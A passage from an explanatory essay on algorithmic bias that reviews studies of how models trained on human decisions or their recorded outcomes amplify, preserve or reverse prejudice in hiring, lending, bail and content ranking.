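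The effect is much larger when the model has little information about merit. In the earlier example, selectors accepted 60% of A and 30% of B, and the model's only input was a proxy for the group. If the designers accept everyone who scores above 0.5, they accept all the applicants who lack the proxy, who are 900 of the 1,000 in A and 100 of the 1,000 in B. This widens the gap from 30 points to 80. If the model had the group label, the same rule would accept all of A and none of B.

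This rule matched 62% of the selectors' decisions, the highest share possible for a model with only the proxy. The designers could instead draw lots, giving each applicant a chance equal to their score. That would keep the gap to 19 points, but it would match only about 53% of past decisions, and few employers would want to explain a lottery to applicants.

Getting the total right is not enough either. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), a paper on image recognition, describes the common-sense adjustment of setting the cut-off so that the model predicts yes as often as yes appears in the training data. In the example, the selectors accepted 900 people and the cut-off at 0.5 accepts 1,000, so the designers would need to drop 100. Because all the accepted applicants have the same score, the 100 would have to be chosen at random, which would leave about 81% of A and 9% of B accepted, still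 a gap of 72 points.

Better information about merit reduces the exaggeration. Suppose the selectors had consistently taken the best 60% of A and the best 30% of B, and the file showed merit and group exactly. Every score would then be 0 or 1, and a cut-off at 0.5 would reproduce the original 30-point gap. A theorem in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) limits the exaggeration for models whose probabilities are accurate. If the features carry no information, choosing the most likely label gives everyone the most common one, while perfect prediction produces no exaggeration. Between these extremes, the exaggeration can be no larger than the model's average error. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) makes the related point that when the data barely separate the two classes, a minimal initial imbalance can lead even the best possible classifier to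 predict one label nearly always.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied when trained models exaggerate the biases in their training data. This seemed to happen mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than what the model was meant to predict. This is worrying for hiring, because a résumé may well reveal an applicant's sex more clearly than whether a recruiter would have liked them.

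### A small bias about sad faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that a model trained on real human judgments exaggerated them, and then measured how the model affected people. Fifty volunteers each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended the faces from sad and happy photographs, so they knew the right answers, and exactly half of the sets were more sad. They trained an image-recognition model on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. A second group of 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the model.

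| Who judged | Share of answers "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First 50 people, alone | 53.1% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| 50 new people, alone | 49.9% |
| The new people, average over 300 trials with the model | 56.3% |
| The new people, last 50 of those trials | 61.4% |

The volunteers had a bias of 3 points, but the model trained on their answers had a bias of 15 points. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot retrained the model with other labels. When they used correct labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", the model had a bias of 3 points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", the model answered "more sad" every time. The theorem about cut-offs predicts this pattern. The volunteers' labels fell between these two cases, since they were right only 63% of the time.

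The model trained on those answers was right 66% of the time, so it was at least as accurate as the people it copied, but it was five times as biased. (With 300 test sets, a difference of 3 points in accuracy could be chance, but the difference in bias could not.) Early mistakes also stay in the record even if people get over them. The volunteers' bias had been fading, as they answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first quarter of the session and 51.9% after that.

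The new people answered each question before they saw the model's answer, so the last two rows of the table show what they had learned from earlier trials. They could then change their answer, and did so about a third of the time when the model disagreed. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with answers from other people, participants changed their minds in only 11% of disagreements and their bias did not grow. The label explained part of the difference, since bias in the last block reached 55.3% instead of 61.4% when the researchers presented the model as another person.

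These results concern a mistake about faces that involved no prejudice or private interest. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the second group's answers, so the "snowball effect" they describe is an extrapolation, and they say that nobody yet knows how long the effect on people lasts. They found a similar effect on a social judgment. After 100 people looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, the share of trials in which they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager rose from 32% to 38%. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. AI can also make people more accurate, as it did in a task about moving dots when the algorithm they worked with was accurate.

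### Screening with a biased recommender

Employers often answer worries about hiring software by saying that a person makes the final decision. In a survey cited in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much such reviewers correct the software. They asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates to interview for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each time, participants had four minutes to pick three out of five men. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified. The fifth man was unqualified and was included partly to disguise the study's purpose.

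The experiment used a simulated recommender whose recommendations the researchers wrote themselves, so it gives no evidence about how a model picks up bias from human decisions. They did, however, base the "moderate" level of bias on real language models, using the method of an earlier audit. At the "severe" level, the simulated system recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) summarises the earlier audit, in which Black men fared especially badly.

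With no recommendations, participants choosing for well-paid jobs picked more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. When a moderately biased system favoured white candidates in 74% of its recommendations, participants favoured them 75% of the time. When the system always favoured white candidates, participants did so 90% of the time, and when it never did, they did so 9% of the time. Participants therefore reproduced the moderate bias in full and reduced the most extreme bias by only about 10 percentage points. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices substantially towards them.

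The study's design may explain some of this. The four qualified candidates were equally good and participants had to leave one out, so any hint made it easier to break the tie. A recruiter who could see that the recommended candidate was worse might reject the recommendation. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and no one's job depended on their choices. Judges in Sabah and Sarawak, by contrast, followed their sentencing tool in only a third of cases.

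Wilson and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. According to the university's announcement, bias dropped by 13% among these participants. The paper reports only that the order of the tasks had an overall effect that depended on the status of the job, and no single comparison between conditions was statistically significant. The 13% drop is therefore tentative evidence worth following up.

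If reviewers adopt a machine's bias, later records will be harder to interpret. In those records, a recruiter's choice that was influenced by a recommender system looks like any other human choice. A model trained on them could learn from the earlier machine while its designers believe it is learning from people.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Real recruiters seem to have resisted their recommender better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a matching model gives the recruiter a list of 100 CVs, which the recruiter can look through or skip. Either way, the recruiter can also search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and decides whom to contact. The search results do not show names, photographs or sex.

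The matching model learned from candidates' positive and negative replies to recruiters' job offers, so it is not a pure copy of the recruiters. Their choices still shaped the data, because only people they contacted could reply. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned bias from the years before late 2021, when recruiters could still see names and photographs. But if women were less interested than men in the jobs recruiters suggested to them, the model could have learned to recommend fewer women even if every recruiter had been fair.

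The study measures a woman's chance of selection as a fraction of a man's, so 1 means equal chances. If Jobindex had contacted the model's top candidates directly, the ratio would have been 0.70. When recruiters skipped the list and searched for themselves, it was 0.81, and when they looked at the list and then searched, it was 0.85. These ratios compare all the women in the database with all the men, whatever their occupation, so a low ratio partly reflects which jobs needed filling. For example, 85% of the CVs for plumbing and sheet metal work belong to men.

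The model's ratio was 0.64 for its full list of 100, lower than for its top candidates. A stricter cut-off narrowed the gap here, so it does not always widen gaps, and its effect depends on who is near the top.

The best evidence that recruiters corrected the model is that the ratio rose from 0.65 among the recommended candidates whose entries they viewed to 0.79 among those they then contacted. Both figures come from the same vacancies and the same list, so a difference between jobs cannot explain the change. Unlike the participants in the Washington experiment, the recruiters had real differences between candidates to consider and could look for others. Kaya and Bogers think that closer reading of CVs led to more equal choices, although they could not observe how the recruiters decided.

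The evidence that people and model together do better than people alone is weaker. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed. On the vacancies where they consulted it, the model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, which implies roughly 0.68 on the vacancies where they did not. The two sets of vacancies therefore probably differed by about 0.03 from the start, and the combination's advantage over recruiters alone is only 0.04.

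## What changes when the model is trained on results

Unlike a copying model, an outcome model can make predictions that contradict the decisions in the record. If a loan officer thinks badly of group B but B's borrowers repay, the model can learn from those repayments, which are also in the record.

In discussions of criminal justice, people often confuse models trained on human decisions with models trained on results. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, became the best-known example of an allegedly racist algorithm. It forecasts whether the police will arrest a defendant again, and the ProPublica journalists who criticised it checked its scores against later arrests. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), they found a similar overall error rate for black and white defendants. Among people whom the police did not arrest again, however, the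 score had wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often. Because COMPAS predicts arrests, any explanation of this difference has to start from the arrests rather than from judges' sentences.

Forecasts from models trained on results can be more accurate than human ones. An earlier experiment found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly identical results, but the algorithms were more accurate on all three of the other data sets they examined. The gap was especially wide when participants weren't told immediately whether each answer was right, and judges seldom get immediate feedback.

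### Whose results are on file

The main obstacle for a model trained on outcomes is selective labels. The earlier decision-makers no longer supply the labels, but their decisions still determine which cases have one. In the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), a court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant before trial.

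The gap makes models hard to test as well as to train. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data that people collected under the existing system it is meant to improve.

Engineers can leave out the rows without a result and train only on the people who were selected, or they can enter a zero, which counts an applicant nobody interviewed as an applicant who failed. The zero is entered automatically when the label is something like "received a job offer", because a person who never had an interview never received an offer. How these rows are handled can determine whether the model corrects a prejudice or preserves it.

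### A recruiter with moods

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, analysed this with a small mathematical model. A recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two types of candidate to take a test. Type 1 passes with probability p₁ and type 0 with the lower probability p₀. The recruiter gets a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, and an extra payoff b for choosing type 0, which represents prejudice. There is also a random shock η, positive or negative, to the appeal of type 1. It stands for the weather, last night's football and anything else that affects the recruiter's mood but has nothing to do with the candidate. The recruiter chooses the better candidate when

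r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b,

which is the same as

η > r(p₀ − p₁) + b.

Let r = 1, p₁ = 0.6, p₀ = 0.4 and b = 0.5. The shock then has to exceed 0.3. If shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens in about 0.1% of choices. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it happens in about 16%.

Now an engineer receives the file and trains a model to predict who passes, with every untested candidate entered as a failure. Write s for the share of choices in which the recruiter picks type 1. The model's score for type 1 will settle at s·p₁, and its score for type 0 at (1 − s)·p₀. It will rank type 1 higher only if

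s > p₀/(p₀ + p₁),

which is 0.4 here.

| Standard deviation of the shock | Recruiter picks type 1 | Model's score for type 1 | Model's score for type 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.399 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

In the middle row, the recruiter is fairly erratic, and the model still gets the ranking wrong. The model always picks type 0, so its choices pass 40% of the time. The recruiter's choices pass slightly more often, 43% of the time, because the recruiter sometimes picks type 1 by accident.

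If the engineer leaves the untested candidates out, the scores are correct in every row, at 0.6 and 0.4. The noise from the recruiter's moods works as a crude experiment. A copying model would average it away, but for an outcome model it is the only source of information about people the recruiter would otherwise never have tested. The amount of noise determines how much evidence there is. Out of 10,000 choices, the recruiter in the middle row tests about 1,600 candidates of type 1, while the recruiter in the top row tests about 13. With so few, there is roughly one chance in ten that type 1 will look worse than type 0. With no noise, the file contains no results for type 1.

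Cowgill's analysis uses the zeros throughout, and he concludes that an algorithm needs only a little noise to correct a bias that causes large losses in productivity. That is true when the candidates differ greatly. If type 1 passes 90% of the time and type 0 only 10%, the recruiter needs to pick type 1 in just over 10% of choices. With the original candidates, a stronger prejudice needs more noise. The standard deviation has to reach about 1.2 for the model to get the ranking right when b is 0.5, and about 3.2 when b is 1.

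Cowgill also points out that engineers may prefer the wrong data. Models predict the decisions of consistent recruiters best, so engineers who look for a dataset on which models score well will tend to find one with a lot of prejudice and little noise. A model trained on such data has the least chance of correcting the recruiters' decisions.

### Eight hundred software engineers

Cowgill tested a model of this kind on real applicants at a large company and reports the experiment in a later version of the paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020). The company had trained the model on several hundred thousand past applications, with more than a million variables per application, most of them drawn from the wording of the résumés. An application counted as a success if it had led to a job offer. The designers did not correct for selection, so they in effect treated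 every application that had not led to an offer as a failure.

The model scored about 40,000 applications for software engineering jobs at one location. It estimated that about 800 of the applicants had at least a 10% chance of an offer. These applicants were randomly assigned, with equal odds, either to get an interview automatically or to go to a human screener as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

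The screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway. The automatic interviews raised the share interviewed by 30 percentage points, and most of those still not interviewed had withdrawn. The extra interviews therefore went to people whom the model liked and the screeners would have turned down, usually for a lack of qualifications. To estimate how often these people passed, Cowgill divided the increase in offers by the increase in interviews and got 37%.

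That made them 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by how much code they added and deleted. This measure is crude, but the company did not reward it, so nobody had a reason to inflate it. Many came from groups that the screeners tended to pass over, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges, people without a referral or previous experience, women and racial minorities.

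This experiment is much better evidence than a comparison on old data, because it includes results for people whom the usual process would have rejected. It provides less evidence about the people the model would have rejected, because everyone with a low score still went to a human screener and no one was turned away based on the model's score alone.

Why the model worked is less certain. Under Cowgill's theory, zeros in the label should preserve a prejudice unless the screeners were very inconsistent. He says they were, and that the largest gains came from applicants whom screeners seldom chose but judged inconsistently. However, the 2020 draft's section on the role of noise has a heading but no text. The model may also have done well for another reason, such as weighing a few ordinary qualifications better than the screeners did. Cowgill found that a much simpler formula could recover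 70–90% of the gain in productivity.

The experiment also shows that judging a model by its weights can be misleading. A model can give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants, if the screeners penalised inexperience more heavily. Cowgill found that the weight on a trait in the company's model often had the opposite sign to the model's effect on applicants with that trait.

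### Releasing defendants before trial

The most influential study of an outcome model, published in 2018 by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues, used hundreds of thousands of bail cases from New York City. According to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study for policymakers, they trained their model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, which was the only legal basis for the release decision in the city's non-felony cases. They simplified the judge's options to release or detention, ignoring the amount of bail.

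The researchers had no results for defendants whom judges had detained. To get around this, they relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten the model rates as highest risk, and treat those ten as if the judge had detained them. They know what happened to the remaining 80. If fewer of these missed their court date than of the strict judge's 80, the model was better than the strict judge at choosing the extra people to detain.

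This method works only for detaining more people. To estimate what would happen if a court released a detained defendant, the researchers had to assume that the defendant would behave like released defendants with similar files. With that assumption, they simulated a rule that releases defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. The rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures mostly means missing a court date, but the researchers also found reductions in every category of actual crime, including violent crime. A court could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

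The researchers also built a copying model, which predicted whether a judge would release each defendant. Like the models of Goldberg's psychologists, it did better than the people it copied. This suggests that the judges' departures from their usual pattern, such as those prompted by a defendant's manner in court, were mostly noise. But the copying model did worse than the model trained on results.

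One objection is that the judges may not have been trying to do what the model does. A judge might release a risky defendant because detention would cost him his job and leave his children without support. The simulation counts this as a bad forecast, although the judge may have forecast the risk accurately and decided to accept it. In a report on the same data, the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) says that what look like prediction mistakes may reflect the judges' own preferences or information missing from the data. The law did not allow judges to weigh other aims in these cases, which answers part of the objection, but they may have done so anyway. The economist Ashesh Rambachan has developed a test that allows for both preferences and missing information. He estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about risk, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges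 make decisions* reports. That supports the original finding for those judges and leaves the question open for the others.

Randomly assigning judges can also improve a model's training. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used random assignment in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* to correct for the missing results of detained defendants. They also removed a kind of discrimination that arises when defendants who would behave the same way have systematically different files. Their predictions became more accurate, so fairness and accuracy did not conflict in this case.

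All these methods depend on judges disagreeing. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the record contains no results for such defendants. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using the experts' decision as the label in such cases, when there is reason to think that the experts agree because they know something relevant. For those cases, the model again learns to copy decisions rather than predict results. This is sensible if all doctors admit patients with a certain symptom because it is dangerous, but a prejudice shared by every decision-maker would produce equally consistent decisions.

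### When a harsher officer produces a kinder model

In Cowgill's theory, the recruiter's departures from habit are unrelated to merit. But real decision-makers sometimes know something that is not in the file. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out* that an outcome model can then overcorrect, so that the more biased the decision-maker was against a group, the more the model favours that group. They call this bias reversal.

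The loan officer with two thresholds illustrates this. Suppose that among applicants with identical files, the true chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0.70 and 1.00 in both groups, with an average of 0.85. The officer can tell these applicants apart by talking to them, but the file does not record what the officer noticed. As before, the officer lends to members of A whose chance is at least 0.80 and to members of B whose chance is at least 0.90, so the average chance among borrowers is 0.90 in A and 0.95 in B. What a model learns from these cases depends on what its designers train it to predict.

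| What the model predicts | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using borrowers only | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The officer's decision | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Repayment, with refused applicants entered as failures | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The model in the top row scores B higher because B's applicants had to meet a higher standard to get into the data. If the officer raises the threshold for B to 0.95, the model's forecast for B rises to 0.975, while the other two scores for B fall by about half. Rambachan and Roth prove that the scores from the three kinds of model move in these directions in general, not just in this example.

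The favourable forecast is still wrong, because both groups actually repay 85% of the time. The model is too optimistic about both, especially B. A lender who relied on it would probably notice the error once the loans to B fell due.

Bias can also create data, as when the police need less evidence to search members of a group they dislike. These searches find contraband less often, so a model trained to predict contraband will rate the group as lower risk. Rambachan and Roth simulated this with records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which covered over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for each stop as the information hidden from the model, and selectively discarded searches to mimic different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, fewer African Americans fell in the top half of predicted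 risk when the model was trained to predict contraband using only completed searches. More did when it was trained to predict searches, or to predict contraband with unsearched people recorded as carrying none.

The theorem compares a model with the one that would have resulted from a less biased decision-maker, so it doesn't show that the model will treat the group well. It assumes that the decision-maker's hidden information is useful and that the bias acts like a shift in the threshold, whether it comes from dislike or a mistaken belief. By the same logic, favouritism backfires, because a loan officer who is lenient with group B approves weaker borrowers from it, and the model then rates the whole group lower. If the model doesn't see the group label, the effect can go in either direction, depending on how closely the people affected by the bias resemble the other group in the recorded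 data.

### Interviewing people to find out

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used a Fortune 500 company's records of applicants for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science to build a model that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They trained it only on applicants who had been interviewed, so people who never got an interview weren't counted as failures. Selecting applicants with this model would still have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 9.4% to 4.2%.

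Bias reversal was unlikely here because the recruiters seem to have had no useful hidden information. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had noticed real merit that the data didn't record, the applicants chosen by the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Li and colleagues think the problem lies in how ordinary prediction works. A model that extends past patterns to new applicants tends to select from groups with a proven record, and it isn't rewarded for trying people about whom it has little data.

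Their alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty. The method, known as an upper confidence bound, ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances instead of the most likely one. A simplified version is

score = estimated chance + margin of error.

If one type of applicant has had 400 interviews and 100 hires, and another has had 25 interviews and five hires, their estimated chances of being hired are 25% and 20%, so an ordinary model picks the familiar type every time. If the model instead adds a margin of one standard error to each estimate, the scores become 27.2% and 28.0%, and the unfamiliar type gets the next interview. If these applicants keep failing, their margin shrinks and the model stops choosing them. If they do well, their estimate rises and the model learns something it could not have learned from the old record.

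| Who chooses the applicants to interview | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen who are eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary outcome model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with the uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Exploration lowered the rate from 32% to 27%, but the exploring model still did far better than the recruiters on both measures. A version that wasn't given applicants' race, ethnicity or sex still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

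Cowgill changed applicants' chances of an interview, whereas Li and colleagues replayed old applications with models that could learn only from people the company had interviewed. The hiring rates in the table are estimates that fill in missing results from similar applicants. This assumes that applicants who look alike on paper would have had similar results whether or not they were interviewed. That is more plausible here than in a courtroom, because recruiters worked from much the same résumés as the models and did not meet the applicants. Two checks that rely on other assumptions also favoured the models. One used only applicants with known results and found almost no relation between how much recruiters liked an applicant on paper and whether the company hired them.

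Deliberate exploration suits decisions where a mistake wastes an hour of someone's time. It would be much harder to defend a court that released a defendant partly to find out how similar defendants behave, although judges already create that experiment unintentionally when they disagree about whom to release.

### When the result is another decision

The company's hiring rate is a result from the recruiter's point of view, but it also reflects decisions by interviewers, who have to like the applicant and may share the recruiters' prejudices. Li and colleagues partly checked for this with performance ratings and promotions, which were available for a small number of employees, and the models again looked better than a model that copied recruiters. But ratings and promotions are also decisions, made by managers. Cowgill's productivity figures are more independent, since a count of lines of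 code does not depend on whether anyone likes the programmer.

Biased grading limits an outcome model, however good the rest of the data is. In Cowgill's example, 60% of type 1 candidates pass the test, as do 40% of type 0 candidates. If the examiners fail a third of the type 1 candidates who deserved to pass, both types will have a recorded pass rate of 40%. If they fail more than that, the model will rank type 0 higher, even if recruiters select people for the test at random.

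Arrests have the same weakness. Suppose 40% of released people in each of two groups commit another crime, but the police arrest half of the offenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. The rearrest rates will be 20% and 30%. A model that forecasts rearrest perfectly will rate the second group as 50% riskier, and it will look accurate when checked against later arrests. ProPublica could not have detected this kind of error in COMPAS scores, because it compared them with rearrests.

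More data can even make a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that designers should give a model all the data they have because it will ignore whatever does not help. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods heavily, a defendant's address will improve a forecast of arrest. But if people in those neighbourhoods are hardly more likely to commit crimes, including the address can make the same score worse at predicting crime.

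In medicine, the result comparable to an arrest is the cost of care. The standard example comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Patients with the same score did cost about the same, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. This could happen even if the training data included no doctors' decisions about who should get extra care. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that people who compile medical data flag labels with a high risk of bias, and gives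 cost as its example of a stand-in for need.

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem because the medical records also contained diagnoses and test results, which measure illness more directly than spending does. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that nobody can tell from the labels alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from the way people produced the labels. Comparing the labels with another measure of health can sometimes show which it is. This check is harder for courts, because nobody keeps a complete list of the crimes that never led to an arrest.

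## How haste, appearance and the wording of the question enter the record

A model trained to copy Cowgill's recruiter would average away the recruiter's moods, because they changed from one choice to the next. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, cite studies in which judges' decisions varied with the weather, the defendant's birthday and whether the judge's football team had lost. A model cannot learn these effects unless somebody adds the weather reports or the football results to the file. Other conditions hardly vary. If every judge sees the defendant's face, or every moderator answers the same question about every comment, averaging does not remove the effect, so the model learns it.

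### What a photograph predicts

Ludwig and Mullainathan studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers trained two models on 22,696 of these decisions. One used the written file, including the charge, the criminal record, age and sex. The other used only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot. They then tested the two models combined on 9,604 other cases, in which judges had detained 23.3% of defendants.

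Their main measure of accuracy was the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen detained defendant a higher score than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing achieves 0.5. The combined model achieved 0.780 and the photograph alone 0.625, so the face accounts for

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 45%

of what the combined model could predict. If one instead measures the share of variation explained, the face accounts for 27% of the predictable part (0.03 out of 0.11). The 0.11 also means that the file and the photograph together left most of the variation in judges' decisions unexplained. Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest face scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

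Most of what the face scores captured was new. Sex, age, race, skin tone, the facial traits that psychologists already knew about (such as looking trustworthy or dominant) and people's own guesses about whom a judge would detain together explained 22% of the variation in the scores.

To find out what else the model had picked up, Ludwig and Mullainathan used an image generator to make pairs of artificial faces that differed in the model's score but otherwise as little as possible. They showed 50 pairs to each of 54 participants, who guessed which face had the higher score and then learned the answer. With real mug shots, people had guessed the judge's decision correctly only 51.4% of the time. With the artificial pairs, participants reached 67% after some practice. When the researchers asked what the difference was, nearly 40% of participants described how well-groomed the person looked.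 The researchers then made new pairs that matched on grooming, and about 22% of the comments on these described a wide or full face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

Other people rated real mug shots for grooming and heaviness of face, and the ratings predicted judges' detention decisions. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 percentage points less often than the thinnest-faced. These two traits and all the familiar ones together explain 27% of the variation in the model's face scores, so most of what the model found in faces has not been identified.

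These are correlations, but an experiment supports the idea that appearance itself has an effect. Online participants made hypothetical detention decisions, with criminal records and altered faces assigned to each case at random. They were more likely to detain people with worse grooming or thinner faces. The effects were modest, about the same as moving a defendant 4 to 6 places up a list of 100 people ranked by risk.

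### Whether the face is a clue to risk

A judge would have some excuse for paying attention to faces if they revealed who was likely to offend again. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this by comparing how judges react to risk with how they react to faces. When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest was 10 points higher, judges detained 6.1 points more often. When the face score was 10 points higher, they detained 7.0 points more often. If judges used the face only as a clue to rearrest, 10 extra points of face score would have to mean

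10 × (0.6963 / 0.6103) = 11.4

extra points of risk. Among released defendants, they meant 6.1. The face did predict rearrest, then, but only about half as strongly as it would have to in order to explain what the judges did.

Because of selective labels, nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have been rearrested. But they were less than a quarter of the total, so to raise the overall figure to 11.4, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among the detained as among the released. Rearrest risk would then have to differ by 59 points between the top and bottom quarters of face scores. The difference between people arrested for felonies and people arrested for lesser crimes is 7.8 points.

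Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the face scores mostly reflect errors by the judges. But their calculation leaves out the risk of flight, which the law also allows judges to consider. A dishevelled defendant might have no settled address and be more likely to miss a court date. The researchers had people rate the photographs for signs of poverty and mental illness. Grooming and face shape still predicted detention after the researchers controlled for these ratings, which makes flight risk a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

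People who work with judges did not seem to know about the pattern. The researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base these decisions on, and race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned. When the staff guessed from pairs of mug shots whom a judge would detain, they were about as accurate as the photograph model but seemed to rely mostly on different clues.

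This makes the bias hard to audit. At St George's, Collier could expose the deduction for foreign names by entering one applicant twice, because he already suspected names. A copying model with access to the photographs would learn the judges' reaction to them, but its designers would have no reason to run the same test for wide cheeks. Leaving out the photographs might help more than leaving out an input did in the earlier examples. A model that had only the written file would average out much of the reaction to faces, except where the file contains a proxy such as sex, since men had much higher face scores than women.

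### Choosing films against the clock

Decision records rarely show how long each choice took. Psychologists have found that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, and Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, worked out what this means for algorithms that learn from people's clicks. In their model, a person gets some value u from a post or film. The variable g is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the person's own group and 0 if it comes from inside, and b is the strength of the bias. The chance of a click is

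1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = u × (1 − b × g).

Hurry makes b larger. If u is 1, the person clicks on an item from their own group 73% of the time. They click on an equally good item from another group 69% of the time if b is 0.2 and 60% if b is 0.6. The formula works as intended only for items the person likes, because if u is negative, a larger b makes a click on the other group's item more likely. Agan and colleagues allow b to be above zero even when people take their time, so they do not assume that careful choices are free of prejudice.

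A ranking algorithm can make a small difference in click rates much more visible. Suppose that posts from the user's own group have a click rate 1 point higher on average. Observable features typically move a post's rate by 2 points, and unobservable features move it by 10. If the platform took one random post from each group and ranked them by their true click rates, the post from the user's own group would come first 53% of the time. If it ranked them by predicted click rates, which vary less because they reflect only the observable features, that post would come first 64% of the time. The more consistent copy of a prejudiced selector rejected more of group B for the same reason.

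To test the effect of haste, the researchers asked 981 people online to choose four films, each recommended by a stranger. They randomly gave each stranger a name that suggests a particular race and sex. Some participants had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. The others had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a countdown in milliseconds. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 753 white men. The researchers then trained separate models on the hurried and unhurried choices and had each model rank films for the same set of other participants.

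| Advantage for recommendations from the participant's own group | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: chance that participants chose the film | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| First experiment: position in the model's ranking | about 1 place higher | 2.7 places higher |
| Second experiment: chance that participants chose the film | +0.8 points | +0.5 points |
| Second experiment: position in the model's ranking | 1.9 places higher | 3.3 places higher |

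The first experiment fits the theory, although the difference between 1.4 and 3.1 could be due to chance, judging by the reported significance levels. The second does not support the theory, because its participants showed no statistically significant bias in either condition, and the hurried ones favoured their own group slightly less.

The models trained on the second experiment favoured the participants' own group anyway. Agan and colleagues explain that averaging makes a faint bias easier to detect. The result could also be due to chance. Choices in a small sample will lean one way or the other by luck, and a model trained on them will apply the same lean to everyone. Its rankings would then look consistently biased even if another 753 people would have leaned the other way. The effect on people ranked lower is much the same whether the bias began as prejudice or luck.

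### Two rankings on Facebook

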